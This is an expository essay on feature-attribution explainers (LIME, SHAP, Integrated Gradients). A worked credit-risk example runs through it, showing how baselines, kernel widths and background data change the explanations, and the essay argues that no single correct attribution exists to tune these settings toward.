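# Choosing the settings of an explanation method when no correct explanation exists

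## How explainers work and which settings they need

Feature attribution explains a single decision of a machine-learning model. The model takes a record with several features, such as a loan applicant's income, debts and payment history, and returns a number. Feature attribution gives each feature a share of the responsibility for that number. An explainer is the procedure that computes these shares from the trained model and the record. LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients are well-known explainers. People use them mostly for models they can't understand by reading them directly, such as neural networks and large collections of decision trees.

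Assigning shares of a model's score to its input features is only one kind of explanation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, distinguishes attribution from explanation in general, which also includes rules, similar past cases and "what if" examples, and from causal analysis. If an explainer gives credit utilisation a large share of a risk score, that describes how the model arrived at the score but does not imply that paying down a card would make the applicant a safer borrower.

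Every explainer needs several settings in addition to the model and the record, such as a baseline, a kernel width or a sample count. A configuration is one complete choice of these settings. Most software fills them in without telling the user.

A small model lets readers follow the procedures by hand. Suppose a lender computes a risk score r = 2u + d + 3ud, where u is credit utilisation, the fraction of available credit the applicant has drawn, and d is 1 if the applicant has a recent missed payment and 0 otherwise. The lender has declined an applicant with u = 0.8 and d = 1, whose score is 1.6 + 1 + 2.4 = 5.0. The 1.6 comes from utilisation alone and the 1 from the missed payment alone. The 2.4 comes from the two together, and every explainer has to divide it somehow.

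### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. LIME relies on the idea that a complicated model may be roughly linear near a single record, and a linear model is easy to read.

LIME first turns the record into a row of on/off switches. Turning a switch off removes a word from a text or greys out a patch of an image. Settings determine what each switch controls and what "off" means. In the lender example, "off" means u = 0 or d = 0.

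LIME then makes N altered copies of the record by flipping switches at random and runs the model on each copy. This step needs three settings: the perturbation distribution (the rule for drawing the copies), the sample count N, and the random seed.

Each copy z gets a weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original record x. The distance function and the kernel width σ are both settings. A small σ gives distant copies almost no weight.

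Finally LIME fits a linear model g to the model's outputs f(z) by minimising the weighted squared error:

$$\sum_{z} e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2$$

The coefficients of g are the explanation. A limit on how many features g may use is one more setting.

With two features there are only four switch patterns, and the lender's model scores them 5.0 (both on), 1.6 (utilisation only), 1.0 (missed payment only) and 0 (both off). If each pattern comes up equally often and D² counts the switches that are off, the fit with σ = 1 gives coefficients of 3.35 for utilisation and 2.75 for the missed payment. With a very wide kernel, all four patterns count about equally and the coefficients drop to 2.8 and 2.2. Both pairs are correct solutions to different regression problems, because changing the kernel width changes the problem.

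The version of LIME that most people run on tabular data is more elaborate. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) analyses the default implementation mathematically. It cuts each numerical feature into four bins at the quartiles of the training data. To make a copy, it picks a bin for each feature at random, with equal probability, and draws a value inside that bin from a truncated bell curve. A switch is on if the copy landed in the same bin as the original record. The output therefore has the form "utilisation above such-and-such matters", and all applicants who share the same bins have the same target explanation. A copy just across a bin boundary counts as far away even if its value is nearly identical. Because LIME draws each feature separately, the copies lose any correlation between utilisation and missed payments in the real data.

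LIME bins features by default, which is easy to overlook. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) switched binning off because the experiment was about binning and LIME would otherwise have binned the unbinned control too. With binning off, a LIME coefficient is a slope per standard deviation of the feature, so its units change as well as its value.

Garreau and von Luxburg also proved that LIME's coefficients settle around fixed values as the number of copies grows, a result the rest of the subject relies on. These values depend on the model, the bins, the kernel width and the sampling rule. They are the target quantity, which is what an explainer would return with unlimited computation. When the kernel is very wide, the target is the model's average output over copies in the applicant's bin minus its average over copies outside it. A run with a limited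 number of copies differs from the target by an estimation error that varies between runs, so Garreau and von Luxburg usually report 100 runs for each example.

### Shapley values and SHAP

SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for sharing a joint cost among players. Here the players are features, which enter one at a time, starting from a baseline, a reference record with which the explainer compares the applicant. In this example, the baseline is u = 0 and d = 0, with a score of 0. If utilisation enters first, it adds 1.6 to the score, and the missed payment then adds 3.4. If the missed payment enters first, it adds 1.0, and utilisation then adds 4.0. The Shapley value averages over the two orders, giving 2.8 for utilisation and 2.2 for the missed payment. Each feature gets its own term and half of the 2.4 that arises only when both are present.

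For any number of features the formula is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where N is the set of all features, S is a set of features that entered before feature i, and v(S) is the model's output when it has only the features in S. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

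The difficulty is in v(S), because most models cannot run with a feature missing. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) compares several ways to supply the missing value. One method takes it from a single baseline. Another fills it in from many reference records, called the background data, and averages the results. A third, the conditional method, averages the model's output over only those records that match the applicant on the known features. The paper shows that the conditional method can give a large share to a feature the model never uses, if that feature is correlated with one it does use. The rule for missing features is therefore an important setting too.

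*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, defines it by the conditional version. The paper then approximates that version by assuming that features are independent, which turns it into an average over background data. The SHAP Python library uses this approximation. Its maintainers advise using the whole training set as background for small problems, and a single reference value or a summary made by clustering for larger ones. A summary can be unsuitable when categories are stored as integer codes. Patel used 40 real rows instead because the data coded occupations this way, and an average of several codes may not match any occupation.

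Cost is the other difficulty. The formula runs over every subset of features, and twelve features already have 4,096 subsets. Kernel SHAP, the library's general-purpose version, samples subsets and recovers all the attributions from one weighted regression, much as LIME does. What differs is the weighting. Lundberg and Lee proved that the regression returns Shapley values if a subset with s of the M features gets the weight

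$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)}$$

which leaves no kernel width to choose. They describe LIME's weighting as a heuristic choice and point out a cost of it: LIME's numbers need not add up. In the lender's case the two LIME coefficients at σ = 1 sum to 6.1, while the Shapley values sum to 5.0, exactly the gap between the applicant and the baseline.

Kernel SHAP needs a sample count (by default 2,048 plus twice the number of features), a seed, and a rule for how strongly the regression should drop minor features. The maintainers changed the default rule in version 0.47.0, and it now keeps the top ten features. Anyone who upgraded the library without changing their own code may have started getting different explanations.

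### Integrated Gradients

The third explainer needs a model with gradients, which are slopes that measure how fast the output changes as each feature changes, so it works with neural networks but not with collections of decision trees. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) explain in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* why the simplest use of a gradient, reading the slope at the applicant's own record, fails. A model's output can climb steeply as a feature changes and then level off, so that the slope at the record is zero even though the feature caused the whole rise.

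Their remedy is to collect slopes along the whole way from a baseline x′ to the record x, on a straight line:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The formula averages the slope for feature i along the line, then multiplies that average by how far feature i moved. For the lender, with the baseline again at u = 0 and d = 0, the slope for utilisation is 2 + 3d. It averages 3.5 as d goes from 0 to 1, and utilisation moved by 0.8, so its attribution is 3.5 × 0.8 = 2.8. The slope for the missed payment is 1 + 3u, which averages 2.2, and d moved by 1, so its attribution is 2.2 × 1 = 2.2. The formula includes slopes at every point on the line, even at records with half a missed payment, which no applicant can have.

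The result matches the Shapley values here because the most complicated term in the lender's model is a product of two features. Sundararajan and colleagues show that the methods can differ, using a model that returns the smaller of two numbers. For the input (1, 3) and the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first feature, while the Shapley value splits it equally. They concede that preferring either answer "seems somewhat subjective".

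The baseline is the most important setting, and Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one that scores near zero and carries no signal, such as a black image. The straight line is also a choice, though few users reconsider it. A computer approximates the integral with a sum over m steps, so m is a setting too. The exact attributions always add up to the difference between the record's score and the baseline's, so users can check the approximation by comparing its total with that difference. With Sundararajan and colleagues' formula for the sum, ten steps on the lender's model give a total of 5.24 instead of 5.0, and fifty steps give 5.05. They found 20 to 300 steps enough to come within 5 per cent, but used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model whose output was highly nonlinear.

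The *Integrated Gradients* documentation page for Captum, a widely used library for neural networks, lists 50 steps and a more accurate summing rule as the defaults. If the user supplies no baseline, the software uses zero. It reports the adding-up error only on request. The procedure is not random, so there is no seed to set.

### Two kinds of settings

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, proved that these three explainers and five others all approximate the model with a simpler one around the record. They differ in which neighbourhood they use and how they measure the misfit. Some settings therefore determine the neighbourhood or the measure of misfit, while others affect only how accurately the result is computed.

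A practical way to classify a setting is to consider whether it would still matter with unlimited computation. If it would, it is a defining setting, because it helps define the target quantity. Otherwise, it controls only estimation error.

| Explainer | Defining settings | Settings that control only estimation error |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | switches or bins, perturbation distribution, distance function, kernel width, limit on features | sample count, seed |
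| Kernel SHAP | baseline or background data, rule for missing features, limit on features | number of sampled subsets, seed |
| Integrated Gradients | baseline, path | integration steps, summing rule |

Sarpong and Commey list similar defining choices for the whole field, add one for methods that pass credit backwards through a network's layers, and provide a checklist for reporting the choices.

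Drawing more samples brings an explainer closer to its target, and a user can measure the progress. Changing the kernel width or baseline changes the target itself, and more computing can't show which target is better. A comparison that changes both the sample count and the target is hard to interpret. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation (2024)*, a critique of how business researchers use explainers, tests LIME by raising the sample count from 1,000 to 10,000 and the kernel width from about 2.37 to 10,000 together. The extra samples reduce noise, while the larger width turns a local approximation into one that weights near and distant samples alike, so a change in the result could come from either.

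The size of the background data falls under both headings. In *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression*, Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024) treat the background data as a random sample from a whole population. On that view, a small sample adds estimation error, which shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so an error of 10 per cent requires about 100 records and an error of 1 per cent about 10,000. They warn that the error can be large enough to change which features rank highest.

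Suppose one in ten of the lender's applicants has a recent missed payment. Ten records drawn at random will include no such applicant about 35 per cent of the time. A record with d = 1 adds nothing to the declined applicant's share for the missed payment, because replacing a 1 with a 1 changes nothing. A sample without any such records therefore makes the share too high, by roughly a ninth if utilisation is otherwise similar. But if the lender had chosen those ten records as the comparison group, the same number would be correct. Whether it is an error depends on which comparison the lender intended, which the software cannot determine.

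### Fidelity and stability

Fidelity, also called faithfulness, is one of two properties that come up whenever people judge a configuration. It is how closely an explanation matches the model's behaviour, by some stated measure. For LIME the usual measure is R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs across the weighted copies that the linear fit reproduces. The lender's fit at σ = 1 is close for the applicant, predicting 4.83 against a true score of 5.0, but it predicts −1.28 for the copy with both switches off, whose score is 0.

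Stability is how little an explanation changes when the explainer runs again on the same model and the same input. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME variants, calls this "consistency" and lists it alongside correctness, though its term also covers slightly different inputs. Stability alone is easy to achieve. Integrated Gradients is perfectly stable with any baseline, and so would be an explainer that gave every applicant the same two numbers.

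Patel's experiment shows that an explainer can have one of the two properties without the other. Patel trained a model to predict income from census records, froze it, and explained its output for the same 120 people several times with Kernel SHAP and with LIME. Rerunning an explainer with a new seed changed the attributions, and LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than Kernel SHAP. The two had unequal computing budgets, so this compares them only at Patel's settings and does not rank the methods. Patel then grouped ages into bins before they reached the model, in six different ways. Kernel SHAP's attribution to age changed by more than its rerun noise in all six. LIME's did so in only two, measured on its raw scale. In the other four, a researcher who ran LIME once on each version could easily have reported noise as a finding. LIME's R² stayed almost constant throughout, even where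 its attributions changed.

### How people choose settings now

Many configurations are just the library's defaults. Baniecki and colleagues, who study the accuracy of explainers, ran theirs with default settings. The defaults are not always well known. LIME's documentation lists 5,000 samples and quartile bins. A copy of the source code, Hugging Face's *lime tabular*, gives the default kernel width as 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. Garreau and von Luxburg put the 0.75 inside the square root, which gives a width of 3.0 instead of 2.6 for a table with twelve columns.

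Practitioners also choose some settings out of habit. The black image has been a standard baseline since 2017. A baseline of zero is often treated as equivalent, but in data rescaled to have an average of zero, it represents the average record. Han and colleagues report that when explanations disagree, practitioners fall back on rules of thumb such as personal preference.

Some researchers look at examples and adjust the settings until the explanations seem reasonable. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation (2024)*, a study of grain images, reports that heatmaps depend heavily on the settings, and that automatic tuning has nothing to optimise because there is no single measure of a good explanation. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) chose their explainer settings "by manual inspection of representative examples".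 The settings they list include 64 steps and a zero baseline for Integrated Gradients, 256 samples for LIME and 512 for SHAP, but no kernel width for LIME.

Choosing settings by whether the pictures look reasonable tends to favour explanations that point where a person would point. This is a risk because, in Dembinsky and colleagues' own experiments, explanations that agreed better with human expectations were not reliably more faithful to the model. The researchers also had to set the strength of several penalties used in training. For those they had labelled images, so they tried five values of each and kept the one with the highest accuracy.

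## Why there is no correct explanation to tune toward

Engineers choose the settings of a predictive model by holding back some labelled records, trying several settings and keeping the one that predicts the held-back labels best. Nobody has such labels for explanations. In feature attribution, there is usually no fact for a label to record, which is a more basic problem than the collection costs that leave many fields without labels. The argument for this has four premises.

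1. A model's output for one record is a single number.
2. If features interact, dividing that number among them requires a rule.
3. Several rules are reasonable.
4. Nothing in the model selects one of them.

If all four hold, there is no single correct way to divide the score, so nobody can choose an explainer's settings by how close its output comes to a correct division.

### Dividing one score between two features

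In the lender's model, the difficulty is the term 3ud, which supplies 2.4 of the declined applicant's 5.0. The term is zero if either feature is zero, so it belongs to neither feature alone. Asking how much of it comes from utilisation is like asking how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width. The lender still has to allocate the 2.4 between the two features.

| What the lender does with the 2.4 | Utilisation | Missed payment | Total |
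|---|---|---|---|
| splits it equally (the Shapley value) | 2.8 | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| splits it in proportion to the separate effects | 3.1 | 1.9 | 5.0 |
| charges it all to utilisation | 4.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| charges it all to the missed payment | 1.6 | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| counts it in full for both | 4.0 | 3.4 | 7.4 |
| leaves it out and reports it separately | 1.6 | 1.0 | 2.6 |

Every row suits some purpose. A lender who takes the missed payment as given and wants to know what high utilisation adds to it will assign the whole 2.4 to utilisation. If the applicant had used 80 per cent of their credit for years before missing a payment, it is just as natural to assign the 2.4 to the missed payment. Counting it twice shows how the score would change if either feature alone dropped to zero, but the shares then add up to more than the score. An equal split is attractive when nobody has a reason to treat the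 features differently.

The lender cannot use the model to choose between the rows of the table, because it already knows the whole formula and every row fits every score the formula can produce. Scoring more applicants would not rule out any row. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), a paper on research into how models work, calls such ties underdetermination, a term it borrows from the philosopher W. V. Quine for cases where incompatible explanations fit all the available evidence equally well. The paper traces underdetermination to the limits of finite evidence. Attribution is a harder case because the tie remains even though the evidence is complete.

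Even the size of the interaction depends on the zero point the lender chooses for utilisation. Suppose average utilisation is 0.3 and the lender records each applicant's distance from it, v = u − 0.3. The same model is then written r = 0.6 + 2v + 1.9d + 3vd. Every applicant keeps the same score, but the declined applicant's interaction term is now 1.5 instead of 2.4, and the missed payment alone accounts for 1.9 instead of 1.0.

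The argument depends on interaction between the model's inputs. If the lender's model were r = 2u + d, every row of the table would show 1.6 and 1.0. The lender would still have to choose a baseline, but that choice would determine the explanation. People rarely need an explanation method for a model this simple.

### Looking for the reason inside the model

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) make the same case about real models in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. They argue that a complicated model's decision generally has no "true internal reason", and that even experts who took the model apart could not find a unique one. Their paper is mainly about disputes in which the explainer's owner and the explanation's recipient want different things, but this argument does not depend on a dispute.

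There can still be a true explanation of the outcome itself. Bordt and colleagues imagine a patient whose disease came from smoking, and a diagnostic model whose data include age but not smoking. An explainer can point to age but never to the real cause. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) explain that "ground truth" can mean either the features that produce the outcome or the features that influence the model's prediction, even when the model relies on a spurious correlation. Explainers are meant to describe the model's behaviour, so a medical discovery about smoking would not provide the correct explanation of the model's prediction.

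Bordt and colleagues used four explainers on one person's predicted income, which came from a large collection of decision trees with twelve input features. SHAP gave a large share to the first feature, while DiCE, a method based on "what if" examples, gave the largest share to the ninth. The explainers measure different things, and Bordt and colleagues say this is their point, since each is a plausible way of making "contribution" precise. The disagreement proves little by itself, because some of the explainers could simply be wrong. It matters here only because nobody can say what a correct explainer should output.

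Bordt and colleagues compare choosing between explanations to clustering, the task of sorting records into groups without labels. A shop can group its customers by what they buy or by where they live. Either grouping may be useful, but it makes no sense to ask which is more correct. The researchers think the same is true of two competing explanations.

Bordt and colleagues concede that researchers can still devise sanity checks and reject explainers that fail them, such as an explainer whose output does not depend on the model at all. Such checks are worth running. On breast-cancer data, Bordt and colleagues found that SHAP explanations of a classifier with 96 per cent accuracy were hard to tell from explanations of the same classifier trained on random labels. They also accept that in some cases researchers can find good default settings, and they cite work on LIME's kernel width. Many explanations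 are wrong even though no single one is correct, for instance one that gives the applicant's missed payment a negative share. But several different explanations can pass the checks, which cannot determine which of them to choose.

Han and colleagues propose a stricter check, which is that an explainer should recover the coefficients of a linear model. For r = 2u + d, these are 2 and 1. The plain gradient returns them, whereas Integrated Gradients, LIME and Kernel SHAP return the coefficients multiplied by the applicant's values, 1.6 and 1.0. The check is sensible if the user wants slopes, but it doesn't help with the 2.4 because it applies only to linear models, which have no such term. Among the methods that pass, Han and colleagues would choose the one whose neighbourhood suits the context.

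### What two theorems establish

Two formal results often come up in this debate, and people tend to summarise both as "explanations are impossible". Each is narrower than that.

Han and colleagues proved what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let f be the model, x₀ the record and 𝒢 the class of simple models that may serve as explanations, usually linear ones. Let ℓ be a loss whose average over a neighbourhood is zero exactly when the simple model matches f throughout it. Define the distance between f and the class as

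$$d(f,\mathcal G)=\min_{g\in\mathcal G}\;\max_{x\in\mathcal X}\;\ell(f,g,0,x)$$

which is the worst error that even the best simple model must make somewhere. The theorem then states that if an explanation g* has a loss of at most ε everywhere in one neighbourhood Z₁, another neighbourhood Z₂ always exists in which

$$\max_{\xi_2\sim Z_2}\;\ell(f,g^*,x_0,\xi_2)\;\ge\;d(f,\mathcal G)$$

The proof takes the input where g* has its worst error and lets Z₂ be the straight line from the record to that input. The worst error of g* on this line is at least the worst error of the best simple model, which g* cannot beat. The proof makes no assumption about the type of model or data.

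In the lender's case, with utilisation between 0 and 1 and loss measured as absolute error, the distance is 0.75, so every linear formula misses some applicant's score by at least that much. An explanation fitted only to applicants with a missed payment can be perfect, because their score is 5u + 1. Applicants with no missed payment score 2u, so an explanation with a slope of 5 misses some of their scores by at least 1.5, whatever weight it gives to d.

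The theorem guarantees nothing when the distance is zero, as it is when a linear model is explained by a linear one. Z₂ can also extend far from the record, so the theorem does not show that an explanation fails nearby. It is therefore futile to ask for the best explanation without naming a neighbourhood. Once someone names the neighbourhood and the loss, a best explanation exists, but the theorem gives no reason to choose one neighbourhood over another. Han and colleagues saw this dependence on the neighbourhood in a network that predicts life expectancy. When they set the features ranked least important to zero, LIME, Kernel SHAP and Integrated Gradients were best at identifying unimportant features. When they added random noise to those features instead, plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the record, did best.

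In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask what a person can infer about a model from an attribution. Their main theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the record and its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution is what it would get if its own function were the whole model.

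Suppose a user wants to know how the model behaves when feature j moves by at most δ from its current value, and has two candidate behaviours in mind, such as "the score rises" and "the score falls". The user applies some test to the attributions and picks one. Specificity is the probability of correctly picking "rises", taken for the least favourable model that rises. Sensitivity is the probability of correctly picking "falls", for the least favourable model that falls. The theorem states that for every complete and linear method and every test based only on its attributions,

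$$\text{specificity}\;\le\;1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip already achieves 0.5 for each, so no such test is guaranteed to beat guessing.

The theorem needs two assumptions. The first is that the feature can take values outside the range in question and the baseline has some probability of falling there. The second is that the class of possible models contains every function that follows either candidate behaviour inside the range and continues outside it in two linear pieces. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that ordinary neural networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption. The theorem would not cover a lender who knew in advance that the score had the form au + bd + cud.

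An example with one feature shows that models with the same attribution can behave differently locally. Suppose a score depends only on utilisation, and the baseline is u = 0 with a score of 0. Completeness then forces the attribution to equal the score. In one model, the score rises steadily to 4.0 at u = 0.8 and keeps rising. In another, it rises to 4.2 at u = 0.7 and then falls, passing 4.0 at u = 0.8. At u = 0.8, utilisation gets an attribution of 4.0 in both models, but a small cut in utilisation lowers the first score and raises the second. Bilodeau and colleagues proved more generally that for any local behaviour and any attribution value, some model in the class has both.

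To check whether the theorem's worst cases are rare in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. They tested whether they could use attributions to determine if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did well on images. Bilodeau and colleagues also cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival results, an inference the theorem does not support.

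*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that useful local explanations cannot exist for arbitrarily complex functions. This holds even when a developer is honestly debugging their own model and the algorithm makes no estimation error, so more samples would not provide the missing information.

Han and colleagues show that a simple model that fits one region must fail in another, and Bilodeau and colleagues show that a complete and linear attribution may reveal nothing about behaviour near the record. Neither theorem proves that a correct attribution does not exist. The case against a unique answer still rests on the 2.4, because no fact determines which feature it belongs to.

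### Do the Shapley axioms supply the answer?

Defenders of SHAP can fairly reply that the Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, a player who never changes the value gets nothing, players with identical effects get identical shares, and when two games are added together, each player's share is the sum of their shares in the separate games. Anyone who accepts these conditions must split the 2.4 equally and reject the other rows of the table.

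The axioms determine unique Shapley values only after somebody has chosen the rule for missing features, because that rule gives every v(S) its value. The equal split in the table, 2.8 and 2.2, assumes a baseline of zero. With a baseline of average utilisation, u = 0.3, and no missed payment, the Shapley values are 1.75 and 2.65, which satisfy every axiom just as the first pair does but make the missed payment the main reason for the refusal.

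Bordt and colleagues make this point about the many versions of SHAP, and add that two versions can be seen either as different methods or as different settings of one method. The axioms usefully reduce the number of open choices, but they leave open the ones that can reverse the ranking in this example.

### Models built to have known attributions

Another reply is that researchers can tune explainers on hand-built models before using them on real ones. If they write every weight of a network themselves, they should know what each feature contributes.

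Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) offer a well-made benchmark of this kind in *XAI-Units*, using handcrafted networks that each isolate one behaviour. They know all the weights, just as the lender knows the whole formula. To get from weights to attributions, they replace features with a baseline, nearly always zero, which they justify as a choice that people typically consider neutral. A user who tuned an explainer's baseline against these answers would mainly be testing whether it matched the benchmark's baseline.

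Lee and colleagues' benchmark uses two different rules to attribute interactions. In one test, a switch changes the weight of a number, just as a missed payment raises the slope of utilisation from 2 to 5 in the lender's model. Lee and colleagues define the correct attribution by removing the number first and the switch second, which would give 4.0 to utilisation and 1.0 to the missed payment. In another test, a switch cancels a number's effect, and they remove the switch first. That order would give 1.6 to utilisation and 3.4 to the missed payment, so the two rules assign the 2.4 from the interaction to opposite features. On the test with the changing weight, an explainer that estimates Shapley values had an average squared error of 0.073, while Integrated Gradients had an error of zero. Part of the Shapley error would remain with unlimited sampling, because the Shapley value splits the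 interaction between the two features, while the benchmark's rule assigns all of it to one.

Lee and colleagues provide no ground truth for general logical formulas because they consider a baseline hard to define. That is the honest choice. The same difficulty exists in the tests where zero looks like a natural baseline, but it is harder to see there.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues try to avoid using a baseline. For tabular data, they restrict each feature to 100 equal steps, lower one feature by a single step, and take the change in the model's output as that feature's true importance. But a one-step drop is also a rule, and its result depends on the size of the step. If the lender recorded utilisation in steps of 0.01 and the missed payment as yes or no, utilisation would have an importance of 0.05 and the missed payment 3.4. Recording utilisation in steps of 0.1 would multiply its importance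 by ten without changing the model. For black-and-white images, they remove part of the picture by setting its pixels to zero, which is also the replacement value they give LIME, Kernel SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

Expert annotations do not reliably provide a correct explanation either. In the grain study, *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, an annotator marked the parts of each grain that indicated disease or damage. Some diseases make the whole grain look unhealthy, and when a grain has lost part of its husk, it is unclear whether to mark the bare patch or its edge. The researchers kept only images where the annotation was obvious. Even in those images, a network may rely on patterns that no expert would mark.

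These benchmarks are still useful as sanity checks because some of their answers hold under any reasonable rule. For example, a feature that cannot affect the output should get a zero. Lee and colleagues used a test of that kind to find a fault in Captum's version of the explainer DeepLIFT. Its error was 62.9 by default and zero after they applied the method as its inventors had described it.

### Replacing the explanation with a concrete task

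The best solution is to ask a question that has a correct answer. Suppose the applicant wants to know what would happen to the score if they cut utilisation from 0.8 to 0.5 and nothing else changed. The lender runs the model and finds that the score falls by 1.5, from 5.0 to 3.5, without needing a rule for dividing the 2.4. Someone who scaled down the Shapley share of 2.8 in proportion would have wrongly predicted a fall of 1.05.

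Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this course: define the task precisely, then query the model. They prove that it works for deciding whether an output is sensitive to a feature. Assume the output changes by at most L per unit of input, and the user wants to detect any change of at least ε within a range δ. Checking n random points in the range never raises a false alarm, and detects a real effect with probability of at least

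$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}$$

If the fraction in the brackets is 0.1, 22 queries give better than 90 per cent. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. In the paper's ten-pixel example, 90 per cent takes about 20,000 queries. For very small changes the plain gradient is enough, and the paper proves it can be perfectly reliable there.

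A task can also determine which configuration is better. Bilodeau and colleagues could compute the right answers to their two questions, so they used those answers to compare two baselines for Integrated Gradients. They found that setting every feature to its minimum generally did better than setting it to zero. This is ordinary tuning with real labels, and it makes most sense when direct queries take too much computation to run for every record and a faster explainer can replace them after being checked on a sample.

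Defining the task also requires choices. Bilodeau and colleagues had to decide how far to move each feature, and chose 10 per cent of its range. An applicant can say whether a 10 per cent cut in utilisation is realistic, though few could say anything useful about a kernel width. A more serious limitation is that many people who ask for an explanation have no such task. An applicant who asks "why was I declined?" may want to check for a mistake, judge whether the decision was fair, or decide what to do next, and a configuration that helps with one of these may not help with the others.

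### Why training data are easier to check

Researchers can also attribute a model's output to its training records instead of its input features, by asking which of the thousands of past loans used in training pushed this applicant's score up or down. These methods have settings too, but researchers can test them by leaving some loans out, retraining the model, and seeing how the score changes.

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) used a standard version of that experiment, the linear datamodeling score, in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*. Computing it involves retraining the model on many random subsets of the training data, all the same size. For each subset, the attribution method predicts the effect on the output by adding up the scores of the records in it. The final score is the rank correlation between these predictions and the retrained models' outputs.

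Wang and colleagues retrained 50 models for each experiment and found that settings mattered a great deal. Raising one method's regularisation term (a small number that stabilises the calculation) from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled its score. The best settings differed between datasets. A method called TRAK had seemed to get worse when it kept more detail about the model's gradients, but it improved with more detail once they also tuned the regularisation.

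The check can require hundreds or thousands of retrainings, so Wang and colleagues derived a formula for choosing the regularisation term without retraining. In six test cases, the formula's choice generally scored well and was often close to the best. They could establish this because they had the retraining check to test the formula against. A shortcut for choosing a SHAP baseline has no comparable check unless someone first names a task.

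Training records can interact just as features do. If two past loans are duplicates and either would have been enough, no fact determines how to divide the credit between them. The retraining check still works because it tests predictions about retrained models, a concrete task the field has agreed on, rather than the division itself. A lender can also actually leave out a loan, but can't leave a feature out of a finished model that expects a value in every column. The lender could retrain without the utilisation column, and Bordt and colleagues list retraining on fewer features among the plausible approaches. But the new model might rely on other features that correlate with utilisation, and it would not be the model that declined the applicant.

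## Choosing the baseline and the background data

SHAP and Integrated Gradients both explain the difference between the applicant's score and a reference score, which comes from either a single baseline or an average over background data. People usually don't state which comparison they have in mind. An applicant who asks "why was I declined?" may mean "when most people get a loan" or "when my sister, who also missed a payment, got one", and these questions have different correct answers. A baseline is a good choice if it matches the question the recipient needs answered. The model contains no information about what that question is, so somebody has to find out.

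### One applicant and three references

The lender's risk score is r = 2u + d + 3ud, and the declined applicant, with u = 0.8 and d = 1, scores 5.0. If the reference is someone who uses 20 per cent of their credit and has no recent missed payment, the reference score is 0.4, which leaves a gap of 4.6 to explain.

Baseline Shapley is the version of the Shapley value that takes every missing value from one reference record. It turns the reference into the applicant one feature at a time. If utilisation changes first, the score rises by 1.2, from 0.4 to 1.6, and the missed payment then adds 3.4, bringing it to 5.0. If the missed payment changes first, the score rises by 1.6, from 0.4 to 2.0, and utilisation adds the remaining 3.0. Averaging each feature's contribution over the two orders gives 2.1 for utilisation and 2.5 for the missed payment, which sum to 4.6.

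The same steps with two other references give very different results:

| Reference record | Its score | Gap to 5.0 | Utilisation | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u = 0.2, d = 0 | 0.4 | 4.6 | (1.2 + 3.0)/2 = 2.1 | (3.4 + 1.6)/2 = 2.5 |
| u = 0.6, d = 0 | 1.2 | 3.8 | (0.4 + 1.0)/2 = 0.7 | (3.4 + 2.8)/2 = 3.1 |
| u = 0.2, d = 1 | 2.0 | 3.0 | (3.0 + 3.0)/2 = 3.0 | (0 + 0)/2 = 0 |

The missed payment explains most of the gap when the applicant is compared with a heavy borrower who has a clean record, but none of the gap when the comparison is with a light borrower who has also missed a payment. The two attributions sum exactly to the gap for any reference, so the lender cannot use the adding-up check to choose one.

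Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, derive a general formula for models with a product term. For the lender's model and a reference (u′, d′) it becomes

$$\phi_u=(0.8-u')\left(2+3\cdot\frac{1+d'}{2}\right),\qquad \phi_d=(1-d')\left(1+3\cdot\frac{0.8+u'}{2}\right)$$

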